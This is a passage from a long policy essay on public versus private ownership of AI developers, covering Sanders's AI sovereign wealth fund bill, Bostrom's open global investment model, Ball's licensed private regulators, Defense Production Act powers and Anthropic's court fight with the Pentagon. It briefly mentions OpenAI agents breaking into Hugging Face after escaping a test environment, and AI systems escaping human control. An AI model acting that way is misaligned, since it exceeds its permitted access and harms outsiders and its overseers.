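A 5 percent public stake in OpenAI would not change who runs it, even with full voting rights, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than Altman and give the public the ability to "say no".

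### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November (Franzen, 2026), but Sanders's bill would still be hard to pass. In August, Sanders was its only sponsor, and it was waiting in the Senate Finance Committee (BillTrack50, 2026). It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so he will have to introduce it again. It would then need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto it.

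Senior Democrats seem more interested in ordinary taxes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists the priorities of their leaders on the tax-writing committees, which include taxing AI and data centres and ending a tax break for new equipment. Sanders himself called for a 5 percent wealth tax on billionaires in *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough*. The tax would pay $3,000 to each member of a working-class family, about three times what he expects the AI fund to pay at first.

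Trump is friendlier to the idea of a stake than to most AI legislation. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies in an interview on 28 September, but answered "I might" when TIME asked about taking shares in them. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in the company. By late November Trump was talking about a stake in Nvidia instead, and the White House said people should take the suggestion seriously, according to NDTV Profit's *'Should Take Seriously'*. At the start of December no AI developer had announced a transfer of shares.

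Trump could accept shares without Congress, as he has done elsewhere, but he could not pay their dividends to citizens on his own. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports Tad DeHaven's point that an executive order cannot create a sovereign wealth fund. DeHaven is at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. So the 5 percent proposal also needs a law if the public is to receive any of the money.

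### How much money would each person receive?

OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. For illustration, the table divides a stake in the company among roughly 342 million Americans and assumes that the fund pays out 4 percent of its value each year.

| OpenAI's valuation | Public stake | Value of the stake | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
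|---|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | 5 percent | $42.6 billion | $125 | $4.98 |
| $852 billion | 50 percent | $426 billion | $1,246 | $49.82 |
| $1.25 trillion | 5 percent | $62.5 billion | $183 | $7.31 |
| $1.25 trillion | 50 percent | $625 billion | $1,827 | $73.10 |

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would therefore pay each American about the price of a sandwich each year. The larger sums that Sanders promises depend on how many other companies the bill covers. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could start by paying more than $1,000 a person, which matches a payout of 5 percent of $7 trillion divided by the population. If $7 trillion is a half share, the AI businesses covered are worth $14 trillion, and OpenAI accounts for less than a tenth of that. If all those businesses gave up a 5 percent stake instead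 of half, the same payout rule would yield about $102 a person.

It's also unclear where the cash would come from. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell its shares, though the bill provides only that no payment may require a sale. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, but admitted that many AI companies make no profit. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to a CNBC report that Interfax-Ukraine relayed.

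Dividends go to all shareholders, so a company would have to pay out two dollars for the fund to receive one. To pay the fund 5 percent of its $625 billion stake each year, OpenAI would need to distribute $62.5 billion, well above its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nvidia and other profitable companies could cover part of the gap, but technology companies tend to pay small dividends. The fund would probably have very little cash for its first few years, despite its large holdings.

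Such payments can shrink even when there is cash to make them, as they have in Alaska. The state has put part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to the bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund rose in value over that period, but the dividend fell because the legislature decides each year how much to pay and also needed money for schools and other services. Congress would have the same choice under the bill, which authorises payments without guaranteeing them.

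Alaska also spreads its risk by investing its oil money in thousands of companies around the world, whereas the AI fund would hold only AI and robotics businesses. Such a fund would have lost value when technology shares dropped after the elections.

There is still a good argument for concentrating the fund on AI, which is that it would act as insurance against automation. If AI replaces a lot of workers, AI shares will probably be worth more, so the fund would pay the most when people most needed the money. But this works only if AI companies keep the gains. If models become cheap commodities, as Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders expect, AI companies could earn little even as their customers save on wages. A tax on all companies' profits would then be better insurance than a half share of OpenAI.

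### Shares without control

In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chip maker Intel for roughly 10 percent of its stock. Most of this was money Intel already expected. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) breaks the sum down into $5.7 billion of unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Trump has since claimed that the stake made the government about $60 billion, though this would be a paper gain unless the government sold.

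The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the existing directors on most questions. The deal may have been an excellent investment, but it left the government with less power to steer Intel than it had when it could still attach conditions to the grants. Trump had publicly told Intel's chief executive to resign days before the deal, when the government owned no shares in the company.

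Events at Nvidia in November show this more clearly. The board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reinstated him within two weeks. The White House played an "instrumental role" in his return, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government held no stake in Nvidia at the time, but it decides which countries Nvidia may sell its best chips to, and a company in that position listens to the president whether or not the government owns shares in it.

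Norway's government pension fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, often votes against management, but its stakes in thousands of companies are usually too small to decide the result. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth around $1 trillion. The fund held about 1 percent of Tesla, and shareholders approved the package by a wide margin. A 5 percent holder of an AI company would usually be outvoted too, and it would have even less influence if its shares carried no votes, like Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic.

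The Sanders bill avoids this because the public shareholding would carry half the votes, rather than 1 or 5 percent. But the commissioners would still depend on other people to carry out their decisions. They would have to supervise a whole industry with staff whose salaries the bill caps at under $200,000, far below what AI companies pay their specialists. They could replace a chief executive who released a model too early, but they would probably rely on that executive to tell them about the release.

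### Shareholder, customer and regulator

The most common objection to both plans is that a government with shares in AI companies will regulate them badly. DeHaven notes that the government already buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can sue them. If it also owns part of them, every strict rule costs it money. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and concludes that the government would have a financial reason to help such companies grow.

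Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue from the left that a government that owns AI stock can be expected to weaken regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and suppress competition. They think AI billionaires are open to the idea because the billionaires expect to gain more from friendly policy than they give up in stock. Axios provides some support for this, reporting that some industry leaders think AI would be more popular if every American shared in the wealth. A yearly cheque could make voters, as well as officials, reluctant to support a rule that shrinks it.

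The incentive grows with the fund's stake. Suppose a new safety rule would cut OpenAI's November valuation by a tenth, or $125 billion. A fund that owned 5 percent of the company would lose about $6 billion, and one that owned 50 percent would lose about $63 billion. The smaller loss would barely affect the federal budget, but Congress might well hesitate to pass a rule that would lose the fund $63 billion.

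Critics of public shareholding seldom mention that taxes create the same incentive. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits, which gives it a bigger interest in OpenAI's future earnings than a 5 percent stake would add. Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather tax the energy that data centres use, or the output of AI models. Revenue from either tax would rise with AI use, so a government that depended on it would also have a reason to want more AI. The federal government already has a similar incentive in chip sales without owning any shares. Under a January 2026 rule, it takes a cut of Nvidia's chip sales to China (roughly 15 to 20 percent, according to Mint), but it is also supposed to block any of those sales that endanger national security.

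Shares are still worse than taxes in two ways. Their price can drop on the day a minister or president announces a rule, so officials see the cost immediately. A public shareholder whose directors approved a dangerous release will also be reluctant to investigate it.

Norway is the usual test case. Nathan Sanders and Schneier argue that the Norwegian fund's stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that dependence on them has held back the government's climate policy. But the fund is not allowed to invest in Norway, and its holdings in foreign oil companies are small. Norway depends on oil mainly because the state taxes production heavily and directly owns 67 percent of Equinor, the national oil company. The example is therefore little evidence against small, passive holdings, but it is some evidence against large ones, since the state was free to steer Equinor away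 from oil and has mostly let it keep drilling.

Even the passive fund has had trouble applying its ethical rules, under which it sells companies involved in serious abuses. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell the largest American technology companies, which were among its most valuable holdings. Norway does not regulate these companies in any important way, but it still found their shares too valuable to give up on principle.

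Defenders of the Sanders bill can reply that its fund would have a different mandate. Pension funds and Norway's fund exist to earn money, and Nathan Sanders and Schneier say that this duty crowds out everything else. Under the bill, solvency is only one of five goals, and the commission's directors may sacrifice profit without fear of a lawsuit. This difference is real, but it protects only the commissioners. Congress, having promised people $1,000 a year, would still have to explain why the payment had fallen.

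The bill gives AI companies no money and forbids the fund to rescue them, so Fortune was unfair to call a public stake in companies that burn tens of billions a year "a bailout in a blazer". But the ban covers only the fund's own money. If OpenAI were close to collapse and the public owned half of it, Congress could still vote to save it with other money, and the public's shares would be one more reason to do so.

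### Golden shares and ring-fenced funds

One remedy is a golden share, which gives its holder a veto over certain decisions but little or no claim on profits. British governments kept golden shares in several companies they privatised in the 1980s. The US government received one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. It lets the government block, for instance, the closure of certain plants or a move of the headquarters. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration threatened to use its veto.

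A golden share in an AI developer could let its holder veto the release of a model that had failed safety tests, the sale of the company, or the transfer of its model weights abroad. Since the holder would earn nothing from a release, it would have no financial reason to allow an unsafe one. But a veto cannot make a company do more safety research, and its usefulness depends on who holds it. U.S. Steel's charter gives the powers of its golden share to Trump by name for as long as he is president, and he could use such a share in an AI company to punish a critic as easily as to stop a dangerous model. A law requiring safety tests would bind every company and leave less to one person's judgement, though Congress would have to pass it.

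The other remedy is to take the income without the control and keep the fund separate from the people who write the rules. Norway does much of this. Its central bank manages the pension fund, and one ministry holds the state's shares in Equinor while another licenses the oil fields. An American fund could hold non-voting AI shares alongside thousands of other investments, so a rule that hurt AI companies would barely affect its total value. The Sanders bill includes some separation of this kind. Commissioners may not own AI stock, and they may not take a job at an AI company for five years after they leave. But the bill puts the commission inside the Treasury, which would also collect the tax and write the tax rules, and it makes the same seven people responsible for both the shareholder votes and the money.

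Nathan Sanders and Schneier are probably right that funding public services from AI and stopping dangerous releases need separate tools. A tax or a broad, non-voting fund could raise the money regardless of who sits on OpenAI's board. Stopping a dangerous release requires a veto held by people with no money at stake, and taking half of the stock is a very expensive way to get one.

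## What are the arguments for leaving advanced AI in private hands?

Few defenders of private ownership want to leave AI companies entirely alone. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends broad taxes and general rules instead of public ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom would let a government forbid a dangerous product or even halt the training of new models. Neither wants the state to take over the companies, and between them they give four reasons: private companies innovate faster, several owners can check each other and the state, property rights are a tested institution, and a company can serve customers and admit investors from many countries.

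### Do private companies innovate faster?

Thierer describes a market as a process of discovery, in which many firms try different technical approaches because nobody knows in advance which will work, and customers decide which survive. He points out that hardly anyone had heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. A government that part-owned the companies would have to choose which approaches to fund and which uses to allow, and firms would spend more of their effort pleasing officials.

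The history of language models gives him some support. A planner in 2017 would probably have given the money to Google, whose researchers published the design behind these models that year. But a much smaller company, OpenAI, was the first to turn that design into a product with a mass audience.

Governments have also built difficult things quickly, as the United States did with the moon landing. But NASA had a clear goal, and the discovery argument is strongest when nobody knows in advance what to build. Public money also funded much of the basic research in computing, including the military network that grew into the internet. Sitaraman and Pascal observe that people who want the government to leave the companies alone tend to make an exception for massive public spending on research, which the companies can then turn into products. The American record is therefore good evidence for leaving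 product development to private companies, but not for the view that they can succeed without state support.

Thierer argues against state ownership by citing OECD reports which found that state-owned firms suffer from political interference and unclear lines of responsibility. Many such firms run railways, power stations or banks, so the findings may not apply to an AI laboratory, although politicians would be just as tempted to interfere there.

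China is a harder case for Thierer (2025), who told a congressional subcommittee that he was stunned by how fast the country had caught up in AI. The Chinese government interferes with its technology companies much more than the American government does, so if political direction stifled innovation as badly as he claims, those companies should have fallen further behind. He could fairly answer that private investors own most of them, including DeepSeek. But then China's progress provides little evidence about state ownership, and it suggests that private firms can innovate under heavy state direction.

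The technology industry makes the same argument on its own behalf. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, published by NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, credits American success to "permissionless innovation paired with regulatory humility". Even if that is right about the internet, faster innovation is only good when the product is safe enough to release. It might be worth delaying a model for a few months if it can break into other companies' computers.

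### Several owners as a check on power

Thierer also worries about freedom of speech. If one government decides what AI models may tell people, it can shape what they know. When several companies offer models, a user who gets an evasive answer from one can try another. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, warning that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "distort the production of knowledge itself". As an example of officials using such power, he describes how Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over a talk-show host's jokes about Trump.

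But those broadcasters are privately owned, and Carr could threaten them because they need licences. The airlines were also privately owned in Thierer's best example of capture, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set their fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn concluded that the board protected the airlines at their passengers' expense, and he helped President Carter's administration dismantle it. Both cases count against letting officials approve companies' decisions one at a time, whether the companies are publicly or privately owned. A state owner would have that power and could also dismiss the managers, so Thierer is right that state ownership would make things worse, but private ownership is a weaker protection than he suggests.

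Bostrom adds that private development gives both the company and its government a veto, since a model goes ahead only if the company wants to build it and the government allows it. A state laboratory needs only the government's consent. The double veto works best with a single company. Bostrom acknowledges that if there are several, one may refuse to build a harmful product, only for a rival to build it and take the profit. Competition protects users from censorship and high prices, but it does little to prevent a dangerous release. A single company could prevent one by refusing to build the model, at least within its own country, but its users would have no alternative if it censored them or raised prices.

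### Licensed private regulators

If competition cannot prevent a dangerous release, somebody has to set safety standards, and supporters of private ownership often doubt that a government agency could keep up with the technology. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies do most of the work under government licence. He borrows much of the idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. The scheme would work as follows:

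1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses several private regulators with technical skill and proven independence from the industry.
2. An AI developer may choose one of these regulators and volunteer to meet its standards. The regulator audits the developer once a year.
3. In return, victims cannot sue a certified developer for harm that a user causes by misusing its model. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
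4. The commission reviews the regulators and can withdraw the licence of one that ignores violations. All of that regulator's clients then lose their protection.

The last rule is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator. If two companies choose a lax regulator and one causes a disaster, the other loses its protection too, so both have a reason to choose a stricter one.

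Ball defends the protection from lawsuits by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. If victims could sue AI developers in similar cases, he expects they would sue the richest company involved instead of the guiltiest, and he fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model may supply skills that the user lacks, while a telephone doesn't help a fraudster plan the crime. But telephone companies are closely regulated, and his private regulators would provide similar oversight for AI.

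The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI would have remained liable for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Ball had imagined almost exactly this kind of accident, in which a model escapes from its test environment and harms outsiders.

A bigger weakness is that the scheme is voluntary. A developer that wants to take risks, or that doesn't expect to lose in court, can stay out, and that developer may be the one that most needs supervision. Competing private watchdogs also have a poor record in finance. Before the 2008 crash, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball's collective penalty is harsher than anything those agencies faced. But if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all chose the same regulator, withdrawing that regulator's licence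 would remove protection from most of the industry at once, and the commission might not dare to do it.

To adjust the scheme, Ball suggests that a law could make the regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limit how many staff come from the industry. The law could also end the full protection above some level of damage, such as $500 million. Above that level, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims showed otherwise.

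### How open global investment would work

Ball's scheme doesn't specify who should own the companies. Bostrom thinks almost anyone should be able to, under an arrangement he calls open global investment. One or more private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. The host country would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom regards the present system as a rough version of this arrangement, and he wrote his paper partly to discourage governments from moving away from it. Anthropic's stock-market listing has since brought the present system somewhat closer to his model.

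His main example is a single American company. Private investors, sovereign wealth funds and charities would hold its stock, and even rival powers such as China could buy in, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The company might issue three classes of shares, all with a claim on profits. Class A shares would carry one vote each and be open to everyone. Class B shares would carry ten votes each and Class C shares 1,000, and the company could reserve both for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. It might also give Class C shares to its founders.

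Giving some shares so many more votes than others could easily concentrate control, though Bostrom's numbers are only illustrations and he would like both votes and profits to be widely spread. If 90 of every 100 shares are Class A, nine are Class B and one is Class C, then Classes A and B have 90 votes each and Class C has 1,000. The owners of 1 percent of the stock would cast about 85 percent of the votes.

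The host government would keep the power to block unsafe products, vet technical staff and stop the development of more advanced models until the company met certain standards. Because AI may advance faster than new rules can be written, Bostrom suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials stationed inside the company.

In exchange, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. These promises are meant to rule out laws such as the Sanders bill.

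Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several. The choice changes a good deal:

| | One company | Several companies |
|---|---|---|
| Government help | Subsidies, tax breaks and limits on rivals' access to advanced chips | No special help for a chosen leader |
| Mergers | The company may buy its rivals, and the government waives competition law | Rivals stay separate |
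| Slowing down for safety | Easier, if no foreign developer is close behind | Harder, because a rival may take the lead |
| Profits | One company's shareholders could collect enormous profits | Customers gain more, because competition lowers prices |

Leaving advanced AI to a single company would undermine much of Thierer's case for private ownership, because officials would have to pick the winner and hold back everyone else. Only competition among many companies would keep the process of discovery he values, but those companies would still be under pressure to race.

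### Is share ownership more equal than citizenship?

Bostrom compares Gini coefficients to dispute the common assumption that a government project would be more democratic than a company. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. The calculation ranks the world's people from those with the least to those with the most, then plots the cumulative share of the total they hold against the fraction of people counted so far. If B is the area under that curve, the Gini coefficient is G = 1 − 2B.

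Suppose the United States nationalised AI and gave every American an equal share of the influence. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's people, so the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of the line and then rises straight to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1:

B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

G = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958

Bostrom concludes that a nationalised American project would spread gains and influence less equally than open investment would. He puts the global Gini coefficient for ownership of such a project at about 0.96, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership. Nobody has measured the stock figure properly, but it should be higher than the Gini coefficient of world wealth, which is about 0.89, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1 percent own about 35 percent of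 all wealth and 54 percent of listed shares.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula favors countries with large populations. If a fraction p of the world's people share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the formula reduces to G = 1 − p. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, so a Chinese state project on the same assumption would score 0.83, which is much more equal than the world's stock markets. Few people would prefer it for that reason, because they wouldn't believe that Chinese citizens had an equal say. Bostrom calls the assumption optimistic even for the United States.

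Shares are also a poor measure of influence. At Anthropic, seven founders cast 50.1 percent of the general vote through a single share. Bostrom thinks the world's shares have a Gini coefficient of about 0.91. Even if the other 49.9 percent of Anthropic's votes were spread that evenly, the coefficient for all the votes would be 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.96, the same as for the nationalised project. This figure understates the founders' power, because a bare majority wins every ordinary vote. However, the company's trust elects most of the board.

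Most small investors don't vote their shares themselves. Bostrom notes that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares them to elected representatives, who also act for many people. But unlike citizens, who have one vote each and can remove their representatives, investors have influence that depends on how much they have invested, and if they are dissatisfied they can only move their money elsewhere.

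A state could also share its gains abroad. If the United States divided a fraction t of the project's proceeds equally among everyone in the world, the coefficient would fall to (1 − t) × 0.958. A 5 percent share would be enough to lower it to 0.91.

| Arrangement | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| American state project, equal shares for Americans only | 0.96 |
| The same project, with 5 percent of its proceeds shared worldwide | 0.91 |
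| World stock ownership, by Bostrom's estimate | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Anthropic's general vote, if its public shares were spread like the world's stocks | About 0.96 |
| Chinese state project, equal shares for Chinese citizens only | 0.83 |

Bostrom can reply that governments in many countries would tax a private company's profits and its shareholders' dividends, which would also lower the company's coefficient. He could add that Congress is unlikely to send as much as 5 percent abroad, since American foreign aid has long been well below 1 percent of national income. So the comparison doesn't settle which arrangement is fairer, but it does mean that anyone who calls a national project democratic should explain why about 96 percent of humanity has no vote in it.

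### Property rights and foreign investors

Bostrom expects property rights to be more reliable than an institution governments design specifically for AGI. American law partly supports this. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it in American courts. Promises between governments are often weaker. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the atomic technology the two countries had developed together, although Roosevelt had promised Churchill that their cooperation would continue.

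But foreigners' property is least secure when their country is in conflict with the United States. The president can freeze foreign assets in an emergency. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. A Chinese fund with a large stake in an American AGI company could reasonably expect the same treatment.

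Bostrom suggests several ways a company could protect itself against government seizure. It could put some of its intellectual property into overseas holding companies and spread its data centres across many countries, so that no one government could seize everything. It could also give foreign governments a joint off switch. Suppose six countries each held a cryptographic key, and the data centres ran only while at least three of them kept sending signed messages. It would then take four countries to stop the company. An American president seems very unlikely to allow other countries to switch off data centres on American soil. Assets abroad would also be harder for American regulators to reach, so a company that was well protected against seizure might be difficult to stop in an emergency.

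He also relies on self-interest to protect the company. If politicians and wealthy people in many countries owned shares, they would oppose any attempt to seize it. They would probably also oppose a long pause for safety, because it could cost them as much as a punitive tax.

Open investment might at least make rivals less hostile, because they would profit if an American company succeeded. Bostrom claims only that this might reduce the urgency of China's own AI programme, not that China would give it up today. But a share entitles its owner to dividends and perhaps a vote, not to use the product. Even if China owned 20 percent of the stock, the United States could still forbid the company to sell its best models to China. Foreign shareholding therefore does more to ease the fear of missing out on the profits than the fear of facing an enemy with better AI.

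### What Bostrom's critics say

Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, sorts the criticisms of Bostrom's model into claims that it won't work, that it won't do enough, and that it will have bad side effects.

Critics who say the model won't work doubt that governments would keep their promises. China restricts foreign investment and controls its companies tightly, and some critics no longer trust the United States either. Bostrom replied that weak property rights make the model less likely to come about but no less desirable. He also pointed to strong demand for American government bonds as a sign that investors still trust the country's financial commitments. This is only partly reassuring, because a default on those bonds would damage the whole American economy, while seizing one very rich AI company might be popular.

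*The Equation of Human Unpredictability* objects that the model relies on people to coordinate for the common good, when history is full of greed and failed cooperation. This seems to misread Bostrom, who relies on greed a good deal. He wants powerful people to defend the company because they own part of it.

Critics who think Bostrom's model doesn't do enough point out that it has no special defence against an AI system that escapes human control. Bostrom answered that this danger exists under every form of ownership, and that his model at least gives both the company and the government a chance to stop a risky system. Another critic countered that a treaty to halt development would deal with the danger directly. Bostrom accepts that his model is wrong for people who want to stop AGI altogether, but he thinks researchers are more likely to make AI safe than governments are to shut it down.

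Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raises the complaint about side effects. He says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because he did not want to add to the danger from AI. He objects that the model would protect huge fortunes for founders and early investors who, in his view, have made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that these people invested under the existing rules and that governments should be slow to confiscate their gains afterwards. Bostrom would accept higher taxes on the very largest fortunes, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100 percent.

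Another objection to any plan that relies on shares is that shareholders might be unable to enforce their rights. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI might soon be able to automate most of the economy and disarm every other military power. The project could then decide whether to hand any power back. Foreign shareholders could sue such a company for their dividends, but they would need a government still strong enough to enforce the judgment. Bostrom intends his model only for the period before AI far exceeds human ability, and he hopes people will by then have better advice on what should replace it. But the company's owners would have had years to grow rich and influential, and they might not agree to a replacement.

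## How much control can a government have without owning the companies?

Bostrom would let the host government block unsafe products without owning shares in the company that makes them. Governments can also demand information, write conditions into contracts, ask to see new models before release or order a company to serve the state first. Under soft nationalisation, the state increasingly directs private companies through such methods, and sometimes by taking stakes, without taking the companies over. The United States tried several of these methods on its AI developers in 2026, and one developer, Anthropic, went to court.

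### From reporting duties to a takeover

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the American government to gain control in stages:

1. Companies tell the government about their large training runs, computing clusters, safety tests and accidents.
2. Officials get a say in who may use the riskiest models and whether a company may publish its model weights.
3. The companies come to depend on defence contracts, build some models in secure facilities, and receive chips and electricity on the government's terms.
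4. The government takes a company over, probably only after a crisis or after the earlier stages have failed.

The first stage began in 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a government can also reduce its control.

According to the Cairo Review, a government takeover is unlikely for now because it would raise hard questions about pay, liability, competition law and the constitution. The article lists four events that could change this: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence.

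China has less need to take over its private developers because the state already directs them, partly through registration rules and the supply of computing power. Seizing a leading developer might also drive away the researchers who make it valuable.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of it periodically. Its main provision lets the president make a company accept a government contract and fill it before any other order, if he considers this necessary for national defence. He can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. An AI developer might have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers, and a cloud company might have to reserve a data centre for a laboratory the government favours. Another provision lets the government collect information from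 industry, and the Biden administration relied on it for its reporting rules.

The act originally let the president requisition property as well, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without using the act. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who wanted to take over OpenAI would therefore probably need a new law.

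Lawyers disagree about whether the president could use the act to obtain an AI model without the developer's restrictions on its use. On the narrow view, the act only gives the government priority in buying what a company already sells. The regulations support this, since they let a company reject an order for a product it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms. On the broad view, the president can require any company he finds capable of filling an order to accept it. In 2020 Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build them, so no court had to decide whether he could force it to.

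How easily the government could justify an order would depend largely on what the order demanded. A company can delete a clause from a contract without changing any software. An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks would be harder to justify, because the company would have to create something new. Such an order might also violate the First Amendment, if courts treat a developer's choices about what its model says as speech.

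### When must the government pay?

When the government takes private property, the Fifth Amendment's takings clause normally requires it to pay the market value. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interviewer who put Anthropic's stock-market debut value at almost $2 trillion. That is more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year.

The Takings Clause plainly covers the seizure of shares or data centres, but the government may not have to pay for milder measures. If a rule leaves owners in possession of their property, courts weigh the owners' losses, their reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and usually side with the government. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. By that standard, the government could probably delay an AI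 model for a few months without paying. The developer could argue that land keeps most of its value during a freeze, while a model may be out of date within a year.

It's less clear whether the government could demand a company's model weights. In a 1984 case about the pesticide maker Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that a company cannot claim compensation if it hands over secrets to get a licence, knowing that the government may disclose them. In 2015 the court refused to apply this reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants. A developer would argue that selling AI is not such a benefit either, while the government would argue that it is, like selling pesticides.

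### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed.

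Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. He also thought existing law had not anticipated how much AI could reveal about Americans.

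Both restrictions were written terms with no technical enforcement. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not change or switch off a model once it was in use on the department's systems. The department and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before using it.

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that the company was essential to it.

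Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The department formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the four-page memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so the courts have not had to decide how far its powers extend.

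### Two courts reach different conclusions

Hegseth had acted under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his actions in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while she considered the case. On 8 April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the risk of interfering with military supplies while the United States was fighting Iran.

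The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks had failed |
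| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims, and the court permanently blocked the measures | The government won by two votes to one |

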